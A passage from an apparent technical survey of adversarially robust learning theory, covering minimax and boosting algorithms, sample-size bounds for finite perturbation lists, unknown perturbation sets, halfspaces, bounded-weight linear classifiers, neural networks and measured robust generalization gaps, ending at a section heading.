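Suppose an input has three corruptions, and H contains three classifiers, each wrong on a different one. The adversary can choose the corruption that a given classifier gets wrong, so each classifier has robust loss 1 on this input, and RERM can do no better. Picking one of the three classifiers at random gives robust loss 1/3, because only one of them is wrong on any given corruption. Their majority vote is right on all three corruptions, so its robust loss is 0. Classifiers that each fail against the adversary can therefore do well when combined, and an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores the adversary can supply them.

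If a mixture's loss on an example is below 1/2, then at every corruption more than half of its weight is on correct classifiers, so the weighted majority vote has robust loss 0. Conversely, a vote with robust loss 0 only guarantees that the mixture's loss is below 1/2. Attias (2024), in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, therefore notes that sample-size bounds for mixtures carry over to votes but not the other way round. In the agnostic case, however, the vote's robust error can be up to twice the mixture's average loss, because the vote can fail on every example where the mixture's loss is at least 1/2.

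### The game and the algorithm

On a sample of n examples, the learner chooses a mixture Q of classifiers from H, and the adversary chooses a probability distribution over each example's list. Together these distributions form the adversary's strategy P. The learner's loss is the average, over the examples, of the probability that a classifier drawn from Q is wrong at a corruption drawn from P. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, the order of moves doesn't matter:

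min over Q of [ max over P of the loss ] = max over P of [ min over Q of the loss ].

The common value v is the lowest robust loss that any mixture can achieve on the sample. In the example, v = 1/3, because an adversary who picks each corruption with probability 1/3 makes every classifier wrong a third of the time.

The right-hand side makes the problem computationally easier. Once P is fixed, a single classifier with the smallest weighted error on the pairs (z, y) does at least as well as any mixture. Finding this classifier is an ordinary ERM problem with at most nk labelled points. Feige and colleagues use this in the following algorithm, which builds on work by Freund and Schapire on learning to play repeated games.

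1. Give every corruption of every training example the weight 1.
2. For each example separately, divide the weights by their sum. The results are the adversary's probabilities for this round.
3. Run ERM on all the pairs (z, y), using these probabilities as weights, and keep the classifier it returns.
4. Multiply the weight of each corruption that this classifier gets wrong by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number.
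5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, then output the mixture that picks each of the T classifiers with equal probability.

In the example, all three weights start equal, and ERM returns, say, the classifier that is wrong at the first corruption. That corruption's weight rises to 1 + η, which makes this classifier the worst choice. ERM therefore returns one of the other two classifiers in the second round and the last one in the third. The weights are then equal again and the cycle repeats, so after any multiple of three rounds the output is the uniform mixture.

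To see why the algorithm works in general, consider one training example, and suppose its worst corruption fools M of the T classifiers. The final weight of this corruption is (1 + η)^M, which cannot exceed the total weight of the list. The total starts at no more than k. In round t it grows by a factor of 1 + ηFₜ, where Fₜ is the probability that the adversary's pick fools that round's classifier. Therefore

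(1 + η)^M ≤ k(1 + ηF₁)(1 + ηF₂)⋯(1 + ηF_T).

Taking logarithms, and using η − η² ≤ ln(1 + η) and ln(1 + ηFₜ) ≤ ηFₜ, we get

M/T ≤ (F₁ + … + F_T)/T + η + ln(k)/(ηT).

The left side is the mixture's robust loss on this example. Averaged over the examples, the first term on the right is at most v, because the best mixture has loss at most v against any P, so at least one of its members does too, and ERM finds a classifier at least as good. With η = ε/2 and T = 4 ln(k)/ε², the last two terms add up to ε, so the mixture's robust training loss is within ε of the best possible.

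The theorem of Feige and colleagues requires at least 4n ln(k)/ε² rounds. For n = 1,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.2 million, whereas the calculation above gives about 1,200. The factor n is unnecessary. Their proof sums the losses of all n examples and bounds the total by T, but the correct bound is nT. With that bound, n cancels when the losses are averaged. The difference matters because each round runs ERM on up to 20,000 weighted pairs.

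The algorithm is practical only if ERM can be run efficiently. Two examples with different labels can share a corruption, so every classifier may make mistakes on the corrupted pairs even when one makes none on the original sample. ERM must then find the classifier with the fewest mistakes, which is NP-hard even for linear classifiers.

### How much data a mixture needs

The mixture must do well on new examples as well as on the sample. Even a finite class H has infinitely many mixtures, so a union bound over H is not enough. Feige and colleagues replace each mixture with a plain average of N classifiers drawn from it, where N is of order ln(1/δ)/ε². There are at most |H|^N such averages, so the logarithm of their number grows in proportion to 1/ε². Hoeffding's inequality contributes another factor of 1/ε², so their sample size is of order log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴. For a million classifiers, ε = 0.05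 and δ = 0.01, this is about 2.9 million examples before any constant factor, compared with 15,292 for single classifiers.

This bound does not include k, but the proof seems to require a dependence on k. The proof shows that the average is close to the mixture at any single corrupted input, but the adversary can pick the worst of k. Making the two close at all k inputs at once takes on the order of ln(k/δ)/ε² draws, which adds a factor of about log k to the sample size.

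Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour extended the result to infinite classes and reduced ε⁴ to ε². In the journal version of 2022, Attias and colleagues give the sample size for a class of VC dimension d as

(kd log^(3/2+α)(kd) + log(1/δ))/ε²

for any α > 0, up to a constant that depends on α. For a finite class this is not always an improvement. If log |H| is about as large as d, the new bound is smaller only when k is below roughly 1/ε², which is 100 for ε = 0.1.

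The factor k comes from how Attias and colleagues treat the adversary's choice. If the items on each list are numbered from 1 to k, a mixture's loss at a fixed position j is a weighted average of 0–1 losses, and its robust loss is the largest of these k averages. They call a function of this form a *k-fold maximum*.

Averaging does not increase Rademacher complexity. The correlation of a mixture's loss with random signs is the weighted average of its members' correlations, so no mixture can exceed the best single member. The complexity at each position is therefore at most of order √(d/n), as for ordinary classifiers. To handle the maximum, they use a general theorem that applies even if the k averages come from k unrelated mixtures. This adds a factor of √k and some logarithms, so the complexity of the k-fold maximum is at most of order

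√(kd/n) · log^(3/2+α)(n).

To find the sample size, we set this equal to ε and solve for n. Squaring gives kd/ε² times log^(3+2α)(n), so the power of the logarithm in the published bound should be twice as large, and the logarithm should also involve 1/ε. The published bound's main factor, kd/ε², is correct. A 2021 preprint by Attias and colleagues has √(kd) in place of kd, which cannot be right because for k = 1 it would give about √d/ε² examples, fewer than the d/ε² that ordinary agnostic learning requires. With d = 10, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the preprint's version gives 3,162 examples before logarithms, while the correct one gives 100,000.

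For single classifiers, d log k replaces kd. Attias reports that a different proof technique gives about d log(k)/ε⁴ for mixtures, and lists as an open question whether d log(k)/ε² is possible.

We can get close to this because the learner uses the same mixture at every position. For any mixture and any γ > 0, some average of about ln(2nk)/(2γ²) members of H matches the mixture to within γ at every point on the n lists. As in the bound for single classifiers, H produces at most (enk/d)^d labelings of these points, so the logarithm of the number of different averages is at most of order d log²(nk)/γ². *Chaining*, a standard technique that combines such counts for all values of γ, then gives a Rademacher complexity of order √(d/n) times logarithms of n and k. The resulting sample size is d/ε² times powers of log k and log(d/ε), so most of the factor k comes from allowing a different mixture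 at each position. Whether a single factor of log k is enough remains open.

### More labels and numerical outputs

With more than two labels, the loss on a pair (z, y) is still 0 or 1, so the same proof works if we replace the VC dimension with the *graph dimension*. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that has a reference labeling such that, for every subset, some classifier in H agrees with the reference on exactly that subset. With two labels, it equals the VC dimension. Attias also gives a version in terms of the *Natarajan dimension*, which is smaller and may be easier to compute. For l labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67 log₂(l) times the Natarajan dimension.

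In regression, the classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the absolute or squared error. The relevant quantity is the *fat-shattering dimension* at a scale γ, written fat(γ). It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which we can assign reference values such that, for every way of labeling the inputs "above" or "below", some function in H is on the labeled side of each reference value by at least γ. A smaller γ makes this easier, so fat(γ) grows as γ shrinks.

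Attias gives three bounds for regression. In the simplest, the gap between training and true loss is at most of order √(k/n) times the integral of √fat(γ) over the scales γ, up to logarithms and constants in the scale. For linear functions whose weight vectors and inputs have Euclidean length at most 1, fat(γ) is at most 1/γ², so the integral contributes only a logarithmic factor. About k/ε² examples are then enough for a gap of ε, regardless of the number of coordinates.

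The 2019 conference version by Attias and colleagues contained two errors. The proof of the bound for binary classification relied on a faulty lemma, and the proof described above has replaced it. The other error affected regression. To bound the fat-shattering dimension of a k-fold maximum, they turned numbers into labels, writing 1 for an output at least γ above its reference value, 0 for one at least γ below, and "?" for anything in between. They claimed that one can always replace the question marks with zeros and ones without raising the VC dimension, but Yann Guermeur pointed out that this is false.

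Attias gives a small counterexample with five functions on three inputs:

| Function | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f₃ | ? | 1 | 0 |
| f₄ | 0 | ? | 1 |
| f₅ | 1 | 0 | ? |

If we count only definite labels, no two inputs receive all four patterns, so the VC dimension is 1. The five rows stay distinct however we fill in the question marks. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension 1 produces at most 1 + 3 = 4 labelings of three inputs, so the filled-in class must have a higher dimension. For some infinite classes, every way of filling in the question marks gives an infinite VC dimension.

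The corrected proof works on a finite sample instead. On n points, the question marks can always take values that keep the number of patterns below n^(c·d log n) for some constant c, where d is the VC dimension on definite labels. This bound is slightly more than polynomial in n and adds a factor of log² n to the result. The fat-shattering dimension of a k-fold maximum is then at most of order log(k) log²(n) times the sum of the dimensions of the k classes.

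### Using any PAC learner

ERM is demanding because it has to find the best classifier even when none is perfect. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) showed that any PAC learner for H is enough if the problem is robustly realizable. In that case, some classifier in H is correct on every corruption of every training example, so the nk pairs (z, y) remain realizable under any reweighting, as a PAC learner requires. The learner may be improper, and its classifiers need only have an error of at most 1/3 on the weighted pairs.

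Their method uses *boosting*, which combines many mediocre classifiers into an accurate vote. It keeps a single set of weights over all nk pairs, whereas Feige and colleagues normalise the weights for each example separately. In each round, the PAC learner receives a random sample of pairs and returns a classifier. The method then reduces the weights of the pairs this classifier gets right, relative to the others. After 112 ln(nk) rounds, for every pair, at least 5/9 of the classifiers are right, so their majority vote has zero robust training error. With n = 1,000 and k = 20, this takes 1,110 rounds. If k is instead 2.6 × 10^23, the number of ways to delete ten words out of 1,000, it takes 6,813 rounds.

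The vote now contains more classifiers when the lists are longer, so a bound based on the vote's complexity would still depend on k. Montasser and colleagues therefore draw a smaller set of classifiers at random from the sequence. On the order of d* classifiers are enough to keep the share of correct votes within 1/18 of its original value at every input simultaneously. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the smaller vote is still right at every pair.

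The procedure also runs on two levels. The inner level boosts the PAC learner on a small subset of the original examples, together with all their corruptions, until the vote of the resulting classifiers is robust on that subset. The outer level then boosts these votes over the whole sample. As a result, the number of original examples that determine the final classifier does not grow with k. The sample size is of order dd*²/ε up to logarithms, where d and d* are the VC and dual VC dimensions of the classifiers the PAC learner can output. The number of calls to the PAC learner is of order (log n + log k)² + log(1/δ).

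Montasser and colleagues compare this with the ERM method, which they say takes on the order of k log² k calls. That figure includes the unnecessary factor n in the number of rounds, and n is proportional to k log k. Without that factor, the ERM method needs 4 ln(k)/ε² calls, which is also logarithmic in k. The 2020 method's more important advances are that its sample size does not depend on k and that it works with weaker learners. However, it does not cover the agnostic case. Montasser and colleagues considered two ways to extend it, but one takes time exponential in d and the other makes the sample size depend on k again.

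### Why the number of calls must grow

The dependence on log k is unavoidable for a method that uses only a PAC learner. For every sufficiently large k, Montasser and colleagues construct a perturbation map with lists of length k that is hard for every such method. Whatever the method, there is a class and a PAC learner for it, with outputs of VC dimension 1, for which the method needs at least

log(k)/log(2/ε)

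calls. The only exception is if the training sample is enormous, with more than k⁹/8 examples. They choose the class at random after fixing the method, so the method can find out about the class only from the training sample and the PAC learner's answers. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 5 calls for lists of a million items and 18 for the word deletions. That is far below what their algorithm uses, and the gap between log k and log² k remains.

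No fixed number of calls is therefore enough for every perturbation map, so a general method of this kind cannot handle arbitrary infinite sets. This is a limit on computation rather than data, since the sample size does not depend on k. It may not apply to an infinite set with useful structure, such as a ball combined with a suitable hypothesis class. Learners that can call RERM avoid the dependence on k, but RERM must then handle the infinite set.

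For digital images, log k is finite but large. A small colour image has about 10^3780 alternatives at r = 8/255, so log k is about 8,700 and its square is about 76 million. A bigger obstacle is the memory and time boosting needs to keep a weight for every alternative, both of which are proportional to k.

Montasser and colleagues suggest a way around the memory problem. The weight of a perturbation z depends only on how many of the earlier classifiers were right at z, so the learner can compute it when needed. The learner then needs only a *sampling oracle*, which draws points from U(x) with probabilities proportional to such weights and estimates their total. With it, the learner can draw an example first and then a perturbation of it, without listing U(x). For neural networks, however, building a sampling oracle may be as hard as building a strong attack, because the oracle has to find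 the rare points where many earlier classifiers fail. Montasser and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Bubeck and co-authors that, under plausible assumptions, some problems are easy for an ordinary learner but computationally intractable for a robust one, so no reduction can be efficient in all cases.

### When the learner does not know the perturbations

So far the learner has had a description of U. In practice it may have only an attack program, or the changes it must resist may be hard to define, such as all those a person would not notice. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies this situation, starting with a *perfect attack oracle*. The oracle takes a classifier and an example (x, y), and either confirms that the classifier is right on all of U(x) or returns a point of U(x) where it is wrong.

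A learner can combine several attack oracles by calling them in turn, so it could train against a ball and a list of corruptions at the same time. But the 2020 paper shows that a learner with only an attack oracle and an ordinary PAC learner may have to call the attack oracle k times, even if H has VC dimension 1 and the ordinary learner is ERM.

The learner needs a stronger tool, an *online learner*, which receives examples one at a time in an order that an opponent may choose, predicts each label before seeing it, and then updates its classifier. The *Littlestone dimension* L of the class H is the smallest M for which some online learner makes at most M mistakes on every sequence that a member of H labels correctly. L is at least d and can be much larger.

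The simplest algorithm of Montasser and colleagues, called CycleRobust, works as follows in the realizable case.

1. Start with the online learner's initial classifier.
2. Go through the training examples, calling the attack oracle on each with the current classifier.
3. Whenever the oracle returns a point z, give (z, y) to the online learner, which updates the classifier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the oracle finds nothing in a complete pass through the sample.

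Each successful attack is a mistake by the online learner on a sequence that some member of H labels correctly. The learner makes at most L such mistakes, so the algorithm stops after at most L + 1 passes, even if U(x) is infinite. The resulting classifier has robust error at most ε with (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor.

For example, suppose spam filters flag any message containing a word from a chosen subset of a 1,000-word vocabulary. An online learner can start with all 1,000 words and, whenever it wrongly flags a legitimate message, remove the words that appear in it. Each mistake removes at least one word, so the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a bound in the 2020 paper gives about 460,000 examples and as many calls to the attack oracle, no matter how many rewordings the spammer can choose from.

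The procedure resembles adversarial training, but Montasser and colleagues note that adversarial training has no such guarantee, even against future attacks by the program used in training.

If L is infinite, no learner can succeed with only an attack oracle. For example, suppose the learner must choose a threshold on the real line, and there are two equally likely inputs, 0 with label 0 and 1 with label 1. The adversary can move 0 to any point below a, and 1 to any point from a upwards, but the learner does not know a. Every threshold other than a has a robust error of 1/2 or more. When the learner tries a threshold b, an unhelpful oracle can return a point that reveals little more than whether a is above or below b. The learner can keep narrowing the range but never find a exactly, whereas a learner that knows U can read off a.

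With N possible thresholds, L is about log₂ N. Montasser and colleagues prove that the learner may need about L/2 oracle calls, or ten for a million thresholds. This holds even if the learner knows D, so more data cannot make up for not knowing U. For a general class, however, their lower bound is only of order log log L.

The table gives the main upper bounds for a perfect attack oracle. It omits logarithmic factors and, in the second row, the dependence of the number of calls on ε. In each row, n is the number of examples given in that row.

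| Goal | Examples | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable, robust error ε | L/ε | nL |
| Realizable, fewer examples | dd*²/ε | L times an exponential in d²d*² |
| Agnostic, twice the best error in H plus ε | L/ε² | n² |
| Agnostic, the best error in H plus ε | dd*²/ε² | L times an exponential in n |

The methods in the second and fourth rows have sample sizes that don't depend on L, but they need so many calls that they are only of theoretical interest. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether a number of calls equal to L times a polynomial in d and d* would be enough.

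Real attack programs such as PGD are not perfect oracles, so Montasser and colleagues also consider a setting where they count successful attacks. An attacker who knows the current classifier tries to alter each new example in a stream. The learner predicts a label, finds out the correct one, and updates whenever an attack succeeds. If the problem is robustly realizable, an online learner with the best possible mistake bound, L, suffers at most L successful attacks, whatever U is and however the attacker changes its methods.

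They use the same idea to train a fixed classifier against an imperfect attack program, using a number of examples and calls roughly proportional to L. The classifier then has small error against future attacks by that program, provided the program does not change. The classifier may still fail against a stronger program that finds other points in U(x).

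## Sample-size bounds that use the geometry of the ball

Proper learning can fail in the ball model for artificial classes. But for linear classifiers and some neural networks, we can use the shape of the ball to bound the amount of data needed, without counting the perturbations in it.

### Halfspaces

A *halfspace* classifier answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x + b, where b is a constant offset. The class of all halfspaces on inputs with p coordinates has VC dimension p + 1. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal proved in 2018 that the robust losses also have VC dimension at most p + 1 when the adversary can move each input anywhere within a norm ball around it.

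The reason is that the adversary subtracts the same amount, r‖w‖₁, from the margin of every example. If we count a score of exactly 0 as an error, a halfspace is robustly right on example i when its margin mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) exceeds r‖w‖₁. Suppose the robust losses shattered p + 2 examples. Each margin is a linear function of the p + 1 numbers in w and b, so the margins satisfy a relation

a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + a_(p+2) m_(p+2) = 0

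for every halfspace, with coefficients that depend only on the examples and are not all zero. By flipping all the signs if necessary, we can make the sum of the coefficients non-negative, and then at least one of them is positive. Because the examples are shattered, some halfspace is robustly right on those with positive coefficients and fails on the rest. Each term aᵢmᵢ is then at least aᵢr‖w‖₁, and strictly more when aᵢ is positive. The left side is therefore greater than r‖w‖₁ times the sum of the coefficients, which is at least 0, and this contradicts the relation.

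RERM can therefore learn halfspaces at any radius with on the order of (p + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, as ERM does without an adversary. The counting argument for lists gives a much looser bound on the VC dimension of the robust losses. For small colour images with p = 3,072 and r = 8/255, that bound is about 39 million, while the true value is at most 3,073.

But even 3,073 is large compared with most data sets. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the uniform convergence formula gives a bound of 0.74 on the expected gap between training and true error, with or without an adversary. Yin and colleagues point out that the halfspace result doesn't explain why robust training generalises badly in experiments, and they turn to Rademacher complexity, which depends on the size of the weights rather than their number.

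### Linear classifiers with bounded weights

Suppose the learner chooses w subject to ‖w‖_s ≤ W, where ‖w‖_s is the s-th root of |w₁|^s + … + |w_p|^s. Setting s = 2 limits the Euclidean length of w, and s = 1 limits the sum of the absolute weights. Let s′ be the number with 1/s + 1/s′ = 1, which is 2 for s = 2 and infinite for s = 1. Without an adversary, the Rademacher complexity of the margins on n examples is

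A = (W/n) E‖σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ‖_(s′).

The adversary lowers each margin by r‖w‖₁. If v is the average of the random signs, the complexity becomes

E_σ [ sup over w of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) − r v ‖w‖₁ ].

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so this is at most A plus the expected supremum of −rv‖w‖₁. When v is positive, the best choice is w = 0, which contributes nothing. When v is negative, the best choice makes ‖w‖₁ as large as the constraint permits. Spreading the weight equally over all coordinates does this and gives ‖w‖₁ = W p^(1/s′). Since E|v| is at most 1/√n, and the negative values of v account for half of it, the adversary adds at most

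r W p^(1/s′) / (2√n).

Yin and colleagues prove this bound without the factor of 2 in the denominator. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) adds the 2 and extends the result to other norms.

We can relate margins to errors with the *ramp loss*, which falls from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error exceeds the average worst-case ramp loss on the sample by at most 2/γ times the complexity, plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

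For p = 3,072 and r = 8/255, the factor r p^(1/s′) is 1.74 if the learner limits the Euclidean length of w and 0.03 if it limits the sum of the absolute weights. If W is ten times γ, keeping the adversary's contribution below 0.05 takes about 121,000 examples in the first case and 40 in the second. However, the two constraints allow different classifiers at the same W. A classifier with equal weights and Euclidean length 1 has an absolute weight sum of 55.4. The second constraint allows this classifier only if W is at least 55.4, which makes the adversary's term as large as it is under the first constraint with W = 1. Limiting the sum therefore saves data only if a classifier that relies on few coordinates works well.

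The complexity itself depends on p, as a lower bound by Awasthi and colleagues shows. Their proof uses the facts that σ and −σ are equally likely and that the constraint allows −w whenever it allows w. The complexity therefore stays the same if we reverse the sign of the adversary's term. Averaging the two versions cancels that term, so the complexity is at least A. If we reverse the sign of the data's term instead, the same argument shows that the complexity is also at least r W p^(1/s′)/(2√(2n)). The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most 2.5.

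Yin and colleagues state the same lower bound up to a constant, but their proof has a gap. The proof replaces ‖w‖₁ with a linear expression that equals it only when the signs of w match those of the term that comes from the data. For example, with one coordinate, the largest value of w − 2|w| for |w| ≤ 1 is 0, but their formula gives 1. The error doesn't affect their upper bound.

How much the extra term matters depends on A, which may also grow with p. Under the Euclidean constraint, A is at most W/√n times the typical length of an input. A colour image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 has length 27.7, and the adversary's term adds 0.87 in the same units, or about 3%. For such images, the linear bound gives no reason to expect an adversary to widen the gap much.

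Yin and colleagues separated the two effects in an experiment with handwritten digits. They resized the images to 196, 784 or 3,136 pixels and adjusted the brightness so that each image kept the same Euclidean length. With 1,000 training images, the gap between a linear classifier's robust training error and robust test error grew with the number of pixels. An L1 penalty on the weights reduced the gap, both for the linear classifier and for a four-layer network attacked with PGD.

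For a ball in another norm l_t, Awasthi and colleagues show that p^(1/s′) becomes

max(p^(1 − 1/t − 1/s), 1).

For Euclidean attacks and a Euclidean constraint (t = s = 2), this is 1, and the adversary's term no longer grows with p. The term depends on the dimension only when the constraint on the weights does not suit the attack, so they recommend choosing s with 1/s + 1/t ≥ 1, which for l-infinity attacks means s = 1.

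The factor 1.74 is also the Euclidean distance from the centre of the l-infinity ball to its corners, while the usual Euclidean benchmark for CIFAR-10 has a radius of 0.5. In the models Bunzel analysed, average accuracy under attack was 76.4% on the Euclidean benchmark and 53.4% on the l-infinity one.

### Neural networks

Any class of networks that contains the linear classifiers is at least as complex as they are. Two ReLUs are enough to reproduce a linear function, because max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t. It is therefore unsurprising that the factor √p reappears. Yin and colleagues consider ReLU networks in which the product of the *spectral norms* of the layers is at most B. (The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.) If ℓ is the root mean square length of the inputs, the adversarial complexity is at least of order

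B(ℓ/√n + r√(p/n)).

An earlier upper bound for networks without an adversary depends only logarithmically on the dimension, but it requires a second restriction on the weights.

Upper bounds are harder to prove for networks because a network's worst-case margin has no simple formula. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues replace the worst-case loss with a computable upper bound that others had developed for certificates. If the absolute weights of the first layer add up to at most b₁, and b₂ is a similar limit for the second layer, the adversary contributes 2rb₁b₂/(γ√n). This term has no factor √p, but b₁ limits the weights of all hidden units together. The computable loss may also be much higher than the true worst-case loss, in which case the guarantee is weak even with unlimited data.

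Awasthi and colleagues bound the complexity of the true worst-case loss. For a hidden layer of m units, their bound contains the factor

1 + √(p(m + 1) ln 36),

which is about 1,055 for p = 3,072 and m = 100. Since the sample size grows with the square of the complexity, this factor alone multiplies the number of examples by more than a million. They also give a bound that replaces the factor with counts of how the worst perturbations switch the hidden units on and off. It applies to l_t balls with t strictly between 1 and infinity, which excludes the l-infinity ball.

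A recent approach limits how fast the function can change instead of limiting the weights. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies the class of all L-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1, using squared loss and Euclidean balls. For each function f, let f⁺(x) and f⁻(x) be its highest and lowest values in the ball around x. Both are L-Lipschitz, because moving x moves the whole ball by the same amount. The robust loss at (x, y), which is the worst squared loss over the ball, is the larger of (f⁺(x) − y)² and (f⁻(x) − y)². Both of these are ordinary losses of functions in the same class, so the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses is at most twice that of the ordinary losses. The proof also works for l-infinity balls, since they move with x in the same way.

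The factor of 2 is small, but the class is so rich that learning it is infeasible in high dimensions even without an adversary. The logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within η can grow like (1/η)^p. So the theorem limits how much harder an adversary makes learning, but it doesn't give a useful sample size for images.

More and colleagues also show that if a smooth function overfits noisy labels, its robust true loss must exceed its robust training loss. If the ordinary training loss is T, the robust training loss is at most (√T + Lr)². The true loss, and therefore the robust true loss, is at least the variance of the label noise. With a noise variance of 0.25, T = 0.04 and Lr = 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.09, while the robust true loss is at least 0.25.

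### A distribution on which robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a specific distribution instead of a hypothesis class. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The learner does not know the vector θ, which has p coordinates and length √p, so its coordinates are about 1 in size. The standard deviation σ is a small constant times p^(1/4).

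A single example (x, y) is enough for ordinary classification, because the linear classifier with w = yx has an error of at most 1% with high probability. With n examples, the natural choice for w is the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. For a constant radius r of at most 1/4, this classifier has a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches the order of r²√p.

We can see where √p comes from by comparing the average margin with what the adversary can subtract. The learned w equals θ plus noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate. On fresh examples the average margin is w·θ, which is about p, because the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels. But the noise also makes the weights larger, and the adversary exploits every weight whatever its sign. If the coordinates of θ come from a standard normal distribution, then

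r‖w‖₁ ≈ 0.8 r p √(1 + σ²/n).

For small r, this falls below p only when n exceeds about 0.64 r²σ², and σ² grows like √p.

When p = 1,000,000, σ = 20 and r = 0.25, the ordinary error with one example is about 0.6%, but the adversary can reduce the margin by four times its average, so the robust error is almost 100%. The robust error is still about 98% with ten examples, but it falls to 17% with 20 and to less than 0.1% with 30. A learner that knew θ would have a robust error of practically zero, so the failures come from a lack of data, not from overlap between the classes.

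Schmidt and colleagues prove that other learning methods also need most of these extra examples. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a vector z, the sample average shrunk toward zero to allow for noise. Given only those n examples, new positive inputs are normally distributed around z and new negative ones around −z, with the same spread. If no coordinate of z exceeds r in size, the adversary can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The two distributions then coincide, so every classifier has an expected error of at least 1/2. The largest coordinate of z is typically about √(2n ln(p)/σ²), so the adversary succeeds when n is below roughly r²√p/log p.

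The same two shifts defeat every learner that has seen that sample, so this is a simple model of attacks that transfer between classifiers. However, the logarithm and constants weaken the bound at moderate dimensions. In the example with a million coordinates, the theorem guarantees an expected robust error of at least 29% after one training example, but this lower bound drops to almost zero after two.

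This result is compatible with the halfspace theorem, by which robustness requires no extra data, because that theorem concerns a sample size that works for every distribution. Up to constants and logarithms, that size is p/ε in the realizable case, or 100 million for p = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01. On the Gaussian distribution, an ordinary learner needs one example and a robust learner needs a few dozen, both far below 100 million. The adversary can make learning harder on an easy distribution like this one, but the worst distributions for halfspaces are already so hard that it cannot raise the order of the sample size.

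The number of extra examples that robustness requires also depends on the distribution. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues let every coordinate be −1 or +1 and agree with yθ slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary classification, and robust linear classifiers again need on the order of √p examples, up to a logarithm, when the radius r is comparable to that slight bias. But if a classifier first rounds every coordinate to −1 or +1, it removes any perturbation with r < 1, and one example is enough for robustness too.

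Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the data it needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Ordinary accuracy levelled off with much less data than robust accuracy did.

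### The measured gap

In 2018, Yin and colleagues and Schmidt and colleagues both pointed out that adversarial training generalised badly on CIFAR-10. A network trained with PGD classified about 96% of attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was specific to the attack. On handwritten digits, accuracy on attacked test images was about 90%, close to the figure for training images.

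The gap can now be much smaller. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, discourage the network from relying on misleading backgrounds. On CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, they report that robust training and test accuracy, measured with ten PGD steps, differ by 2.86 percentage points. When they adjusted for the background by class instead of by image, the gap was 3.22 points.

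A small gap does not imply high accuracy. The network with the 2.86-point gap is 54.56% accurate on test images under AutoAttack, which is only slightly better than the 2018 network, although AutoAttack is a stronger test. Its robust training accuracy is presumably far below 96%, so much of the narrowing came from lower training accuracy. Leading methods reach higher accuracy partly by training on generated images, which fits the theory that robust learning needs more data. But this doesn't test any of the formulas above, because the networks and training methods also changed.

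The measured gap can also differ from the true one, because an attack may miss more of the damaging points around test images than around training images, or the reverse.

### Where the proofs need a norm

Rademacher complexity is defined for the robust losses of any perturbation map, and the bound it gives on the generalization gap holds just as generally. The steps that keep the complexity small for balls require stronger assumptions about the perturbations.

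The halfspace proof requires the adversary to subtract the same amount from every margin. This condition can fail for arbitrary lists, even in the plane. Place m inputs near the centre of a circle, all with label +1, and choose a separate point on the circle for each subset of the inputs. Add each point to the lists of the inputs in its subset. A straight line can separate any one of these points from the other points and the inputs, so for every subset some halfspace fails on exactly those inputs. The robust losses therefore shatter all m inputs. If each list also contains the original input, it has 2^(m−1) + 1 items, so lists of 513 items are enough to shatter 10 inputs. With balls of any radius in the plane, the VC dimension of the robust losses is at most 3.

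The proof also works when a finite list of shifts x + u₁, …, x + u_k replaces the full ball, if the shifts are the same for every input and include −u whenever they include u. The amount subtracted is then the largest value of w·u over the list instead of r‖w‖₁. The proof still requires that inputs can be added.

In the linear Rademacher bound, we can separate the adversary's term from the data because the adversary does the same damage, r‖w‖₁, to every example. The factor p^(1/s′) then comes from comparing two norms of w. This separation is impossible when the damage varies between examples, as it does with feature deletion. If the inputs are not vectors, there is no w whose norm we could take.

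The argument of More and colleagues requires a distance between inputs, to define L, and similar sets of alternatives for nearby inputs. If neighbouring inputs have unrelated lists, f⁺ can jump between them however smooth f is. In the Gaussian lower bound, the adversary must be able to shift any input by the vector z, which depends on the training sample. A ball of radius r contains every shift whose coordinates are small enough, but a finite list written before the sample is drawn will almost never contain the shift by z.

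## Replacing a ball by a finite list

The bounds for finite lists don't require a norm, and for single classifiers they depend on the list length k only through log k. They would therefore also apply to balls if a finite list could replace the ball without changing the robust error much. There are several ways to build such a list, each requiring an assumption or a concession.

### Digital inputs

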